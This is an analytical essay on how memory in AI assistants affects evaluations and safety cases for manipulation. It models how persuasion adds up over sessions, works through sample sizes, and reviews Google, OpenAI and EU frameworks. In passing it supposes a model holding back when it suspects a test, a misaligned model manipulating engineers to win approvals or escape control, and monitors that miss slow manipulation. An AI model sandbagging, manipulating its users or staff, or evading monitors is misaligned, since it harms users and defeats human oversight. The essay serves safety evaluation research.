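Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Hackenburg and colleagues started with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which shifted people's views by about 6 points in conversation. They then had another model choose the most promising of at least 12 drafts for each reply, and the effect rose to about 9 points. That made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its weights had not changed, so a developer who tested it without the selection step would have missed about a third of the system's influence.

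Developers also build memory around a model, and testing the model with an empty store doesn't measure how well it would use a full one. Packing a conversation with facts works well in 14 minutes, but a model with a year to influence someone might do better with a slower strategy. Testers can try many prompts in parallel, but each trial of a slow strategy still takes months.

A developer can reply that no test in any field finds a model's maximum capability, and that this is why safety cases include a margin for error. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European rules, treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

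But there is little evidence on how large the margin for memory should be. The two long trials that switched memory on and off did not measure whether memory helped a model influence a particular decision.

A model might also hold back if it suspects a test. Invented notes could make it more likely to suspect one, since thirty notes about a fictional person may not fit together the way a real person's would. An empty store is less likely to raise suspicion, because every new user has one, but it gives the model no memory to exploit.

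### Whether the product adds a means of influence

If the developer tested with memory off and sells the product with memory on, the premise that the product adds nothing is false as written. The developer can instead make the weaker claim that memory adds too little to matter, for which there are several arguments.

The limits of memory stores are a weak reason to think a model cannot manipulate users. Stores lose information, which could leave a manipulative model with a poor record of the user. But in tests by Mehri and colleagues, short notes helped the model more than the complete history did, and MIST showed that leaving things out can itself make an assistant more agreeable. ChatGPT's recall also improved so much in OpenAI's tests between 2025 and 2026 that a safety case relying on the older system's forgetfulness would already need revision.

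User controls don't support the claim that a model cannot manipulate, because that claim has to hold without any safeguards. People can read or delete the memories an assistant has saved about them, or switch the feature off, which makes memory different from a hidden dossier. This is a good reason to offer the controls, but they only help if people use them at the right moment, and people who have come to trust an assistant are unlikely to delete what it has stored about them.

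Memory can leave evidence of how an assistant influenced a user. If an assistant pushed the accountant towards the start-up over five conversations, investigators could read the notes it had saved about her and check which ones it received before each reply. They could also rerun a conversation with a note removed to see whether the reply changes. A stateless model with a consistent bias leaves only transcripts, in which each answer may look reasonable.

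Investigators would need dated copies of the memory store and the exact text the product retrieved for each reply, because background synthesis may have since rewritten the note that mattered. Even then, the important notes may look innocent. For example, "Prefers to approve access requests on Friday afternoons" is useful to an office assistant, but also to a misaligned model trying to get a request approved without much thought.

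If the model writes its own memory notes, it can choose wording that will be useful to it later. If a separate program writes them, the model has less control, although it can still influence what gets saved by what it says in the conversation. In both designs, the record helps people catch manipulation after it starts. It does not show that the model is incapable of manipulation, so it belongs in a safety case that relies on safeguards.

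Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of only 0.43 points from personal information. A sceptic could also cite this result, but it does not cover what happens when the conversations continue.

### Whether repeated influence adds up

A model without memory can still affect someone over many sessions if it always leans the same way, so the premise about repeated conversations was open to doubt even before products had memory. How much influence accumulates depends on how quickly the effect of each session fades.

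*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes a follow-up with its participants in September 2026. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their views again, a median of 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

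A simple calculation, which is only illustrative, shows what these rates could mean for someone who has one persuasive session a month. Suppose that each session adds e points of influence, and that a share r of the existing influence survives until the next month. Just after session n, the total is

Iₙ = rIₙ₋₁ + e

The total stops growing once the amount that fades each month equals the amount that a session adds, which happens at

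I = e / (1 − r)

In the one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Taking r as 0.4 gives a ceiling of about 1.7e. The follow-up at ten months gives a different answer. If the effect faded by the same proportion every month, then

r = (1.9 / 12.9)^(1/10) ≈ 0.83

and the ceiling is about 5.7e (using the unrounded value of r, 0.826).

| Influence after | r = 0.4 | r ≈ 0.83 |
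|---|---|---|
| 1 session | e | e |
| 3 sessions | 1.6e | 2.5e |
| 12 sessions | 1.7e | 5.2e |
| Many sessions | 1.7e | 5.7e |

Neither ceiling is a forecast. If e were 12.9 points, the higher ceiling would be about 74 points, and anyone whose agreement with the policy started above 26 out of 100 could not rise by that much.

The assumption of constant decay is also wrong. About 15% of the AI's effect remained after ten months, whereas almost nothing would have remained if only 40% survived each month. Influence may fade quickly at first and then slowly, but the two studies used different models and questions, so their numbers are not strictly comparable. If 40% survives the first month and what remains then falls steadily to 15% of the original effect by the tenth, the ceiling is about 4.8e. This estimate is also imprecise, ranging from 3.4e to 7.8e across the confidence interval for the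 1.9 points, with everything else unchanged.

A second session is also unlikely to add as much as the first. The user has already heard the best arguments, and other people may have argued the opposite in the meantime. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the extra appeal of warm models shrank with repetition. But many people use an assistant far more often than once a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leaves to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound these effects.

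The formula still shows where memory could matter. Memory could raise e by letting the assistant skip arguments that failed and return to ones that nearly worked. It could raise r by letting the assistant remind a user of an earlier conclusion before it fades. This might happen without any intention to persuade. If an assistant talks a user into an opinion in March and memory saves it as the user's belief, the tendency MIST measured could lead the assistant to agree with that opinion in April.

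An increase in r matters most when r is already high. Raising it from 0.83 to 0.85 would lift the ceiling by about a sixth, from about 5.7e to 6.7e, yet that change in r would be too small to detect in most trials. The effect of a small increase in e also accumulates over repeated sessions. If memory added 0.43 points to every session and did not change r, the extra influence would level off at 0.7 points with the lower survival rate and 2.5 points with the higher one. A trial with a single session measures only e, so it would miss any effect of memory on how long influence lasts.

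### Total influence and the memory increment

A developer could make two different claims about a product with memory. One is that total influence with memory on stays below the harmful level. The other is that the memory increment is small. Writing H for the harmful level, these are

I(on) < H

and

I(on) − I(off) < d

where d is whatever the developer counts as small.

How much influence memory adds is a separate question from whether the product's total influence stays within the limit, H. If H is 10 points and memory raises a model's influence from 2 points to 5, the increase is large but the total is within the limit. If the model already has 12 points of influence without memory, the product exceeds the limit however little memory adds.

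To make the safety case, a developer needs the claim about total influence. Showing that memory adds little influence is useful mainly because it lets the developer reuse older tests run with memory off. If a model had at most 6 points of influence in those tests, and memory adds at most 2, the total is at most 8, and the developer need not repeat every test with memory on. This saves no work if the developer must measure the increment again after each improvement to the memory system.

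That measurement is expensive. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale. With the formula used earlier for the personalisation experiment, an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference requires

n ≈ 15.7 × 25² / 1² ≈ 9,800

people in each arm, meaning each group in the trial. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,100. A trial with memory on for one group and off for the other would therefore need about 19,600 people to detect the smaller difference, nearly three times as many as talked to a persuader in all four experiments of the expert study.

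Researchers can reduce the unexplained spread by asking people for their views beforehand. Assuming that answers before and after correlate at 0.8, the sample needed to detect a 1-point difference falls to about 3,500 people per group. But people drop out of long trials. At the dropout rate in Fang and colleagues' 28-day study, a developer would have to enrol about 25,000 people to finish with 9,800.

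Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that the increment is small. With 1,100 people per group, a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with an increment of about 2 points. To claim that the increment is below 1 point, the developer needs the whole confidence interval to be below 1. An 80% chance of getting that result requires 9,800 people per group if the true increment is zero, and about 39,000 per group if it is half a point.

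A third group, in which the assistant has another user's memory store, would show where any added influence from memory comes from. Suppose an assistant moves people by 10 points with memory off, 11 with a stranger's memories and 13 with their own. The 2-point difference between the last two groups reflects accurate knowledge of the person. The remaining point comes from things that don't depend on whom the notes describe, such as the longer prompt or the instruction to personalise.

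The split matters because the remedies differ. Storing less about people should reduce the gain if most of it comes from accurate knowledge, but if most of it comes from the instruction to personalise, deleting sensitive facts will do little and the developer should change the instruction. The result can mislead if the wrong memories put people off, for instance when an assistant asks a childless man about his daughter. Influence in the third group might then fall to 8 points, and accurate knowledge would seem to be worth 5 points even though most of that difference came from the mistake. The researchers would also need the stranger's consent to use their notes, or would have to invent the notes.

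### What the frameworks ask for

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. A company representative told Axios that a new set of tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

In the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions", and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the level exploratory and gives no number for how large a change counts as substantial. It compares the harm with what would happen in a world without generative AI, so the level concerns a model's total influence rather than what memory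 adds.

Google makes an inability argument for accepting the risk of releasing a model that reaches none of the levels. It reasons that such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute much to severe harm. Google also says it tries to test models with the kinds of additional software that real systems are likely to include. Memory seems to qualify, but neither the definition of the level nor the rules for testing mention it.

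It is also unclear whether a memory upgrade would trigger a new assessment under Google's framework. Google makes a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions with important new capabilities that could undermine the case for release. An upgrade to memory, however, can leave the model unchanged.

Google DeepMind (2026) outlines how it studies manipulation in experiments with people. Researchers record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign them to no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. Afterwards they measure attitude and behaviour again. The outline does not include a comparison between memory on and memory off, or specify which setting the researchers used.

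OpenAI has changed its approach to persuasion more than once. The first (beta) version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the tracked categories. The company said it would instead address the subject through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations into misuse.

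A risk qualifies for tracking under the new rules only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Influence that shifts someone's views over a year is unlikely to meet the last condition, because it is gradual and the person might still change their mind. The criteria therefore tend to exclude the kind of influence that memory would help most.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing and pointed out that the old framework's highest threshold described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act. Restrictions on political campaigning do address some uses of persuasion better than a laboratory test would, as OpenAI argues, but they do little about an assistant that influences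 its own user or a misaligned model that talks to the company's staff.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation, again as an exploratory category. The company says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess this risk, and that monitoring after release may address it better than testing before release. The framework's definition of harmful manipulation focuses on coordinated campaigns such as election interference. A model that manipulated an engineer to escape control might fall under loss of control, a separate category with defined levels. The section on manipulation does not mention memory.

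The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring a test with memory. Companies that sign the code use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's description of that risk covers persuasion of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and mentions "personalised targeting" and "multi-turn interactions".

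Signatories must also test a model in a way that matches how they expect people to use it, including the software and tools around it. The code doesn't mention memory in these provisions. Still, if a company plans to sell an assistant with memory on by default, a test with memory off seems unlikely to match the expected use. The company could argue that testing with a few pasted notes is equivalent to testing with memory, and the wording doesn't rule that out.

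European officials and signatories are still working out what the code means in practice. A taskforce met in March 2026 and discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A scenario covering one user's conversations over a year would be a sensible addition.

| Framework or test | Approach to manipulation | Was memory on or off? |
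|---|---|---|
| Google, 2026 framework | An exploratory capability level | Unstated |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 study design | Attitudes and behaviour after contact with a model | Unstated |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Outside the tracked categories | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, later framework | Mainly monitoring after release | Unstated |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Mandatory assessment that matches expected use | Unstated, but "on" is the natural reading for a product with memory |

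Developers often report their tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. If they offer a manipulation test as evidence about an assistant with memory, they should specify in the card whether memory was on, what the store contained and how many sessions each person had. Having memory on means little if every participant started with an empty store.

### Choices for the developer

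The developer's most direct option is to test the product with a full, realistic memory store. It could use the design proposed earlier for long-term users and their real memories, but run several persuasive sessions with each person. It should also test some stores that contain false entries, since outsiders can plant them. Simulated customers like those in MERIT would be much cheaper but would give weaker evidence.

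A developer can save some effort by first testing the model with a better memory than the product would have. The developer gives the model everything a participant has agreed to share, organised as helpfully as possible, and measures how much more it persuades them than it does without memory. If this adds almost nothing, a less complete version of the same record probably adds little too. The test has to include short summaries as well as full transcripts, because models sometimes do worse with more text.

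A company could also store less. It could leave out fears, health problems and family troubles, delete old notes automatically, or give the assistant no memory of individuals in the places where manipulation would do the most harm. An assistant that helps engineers run a company's AI systems needs to remember the state of the project, but has much less need to remember which engineer is unhappy at work. The restriction has to cover searches of old chats and connected email too, or the model can find the same facts there. Storing less would also make the assistant worse at some of the things people like about memory, and it would not stop a model that is biased in the same way in every session.

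The developer could instead make a narrower claim. A trial can support the claim that, in one conversation with memory off, the model moves opinions on public policy by less than 15 points. If someone has run a trial of 12 sessions over three months, the developer can make a claim about that too. Claims with these limits are honest, but use of the product will usually exceed the limits within weeks, and the developer then needs another argument to cover that use.

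That argument will probably rest on safeguards rather than on a claim that the model can't manipulate an engineer. The developer makes sure that persuading one engineer isn't enough, for example by requiring two people to approve any transfer of the model's weights. It also monitors conversations, and tests the monitor by having a model attempt manipulation and counting how often the monitor detects it. Information from real use can also help. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the EU's AI Office raised this in July as a complement to tests before release.

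Slow manipulation gives a monitor more chances. If it had a 10% chance of flagging each manipulative session, and the chances were independent, it would flag at least one of twelve sessions with probability

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

But the monitor's chances of catching each of the twelve sessions may well not be independent. If every session looks innocent for the same reason, a monitor that misses the first will probably miss the rest. It would do better to examine all twelve together, along with the notes the model received each time, but then the company's software, and sometimes its staff, would go through months of a user's private conversations.
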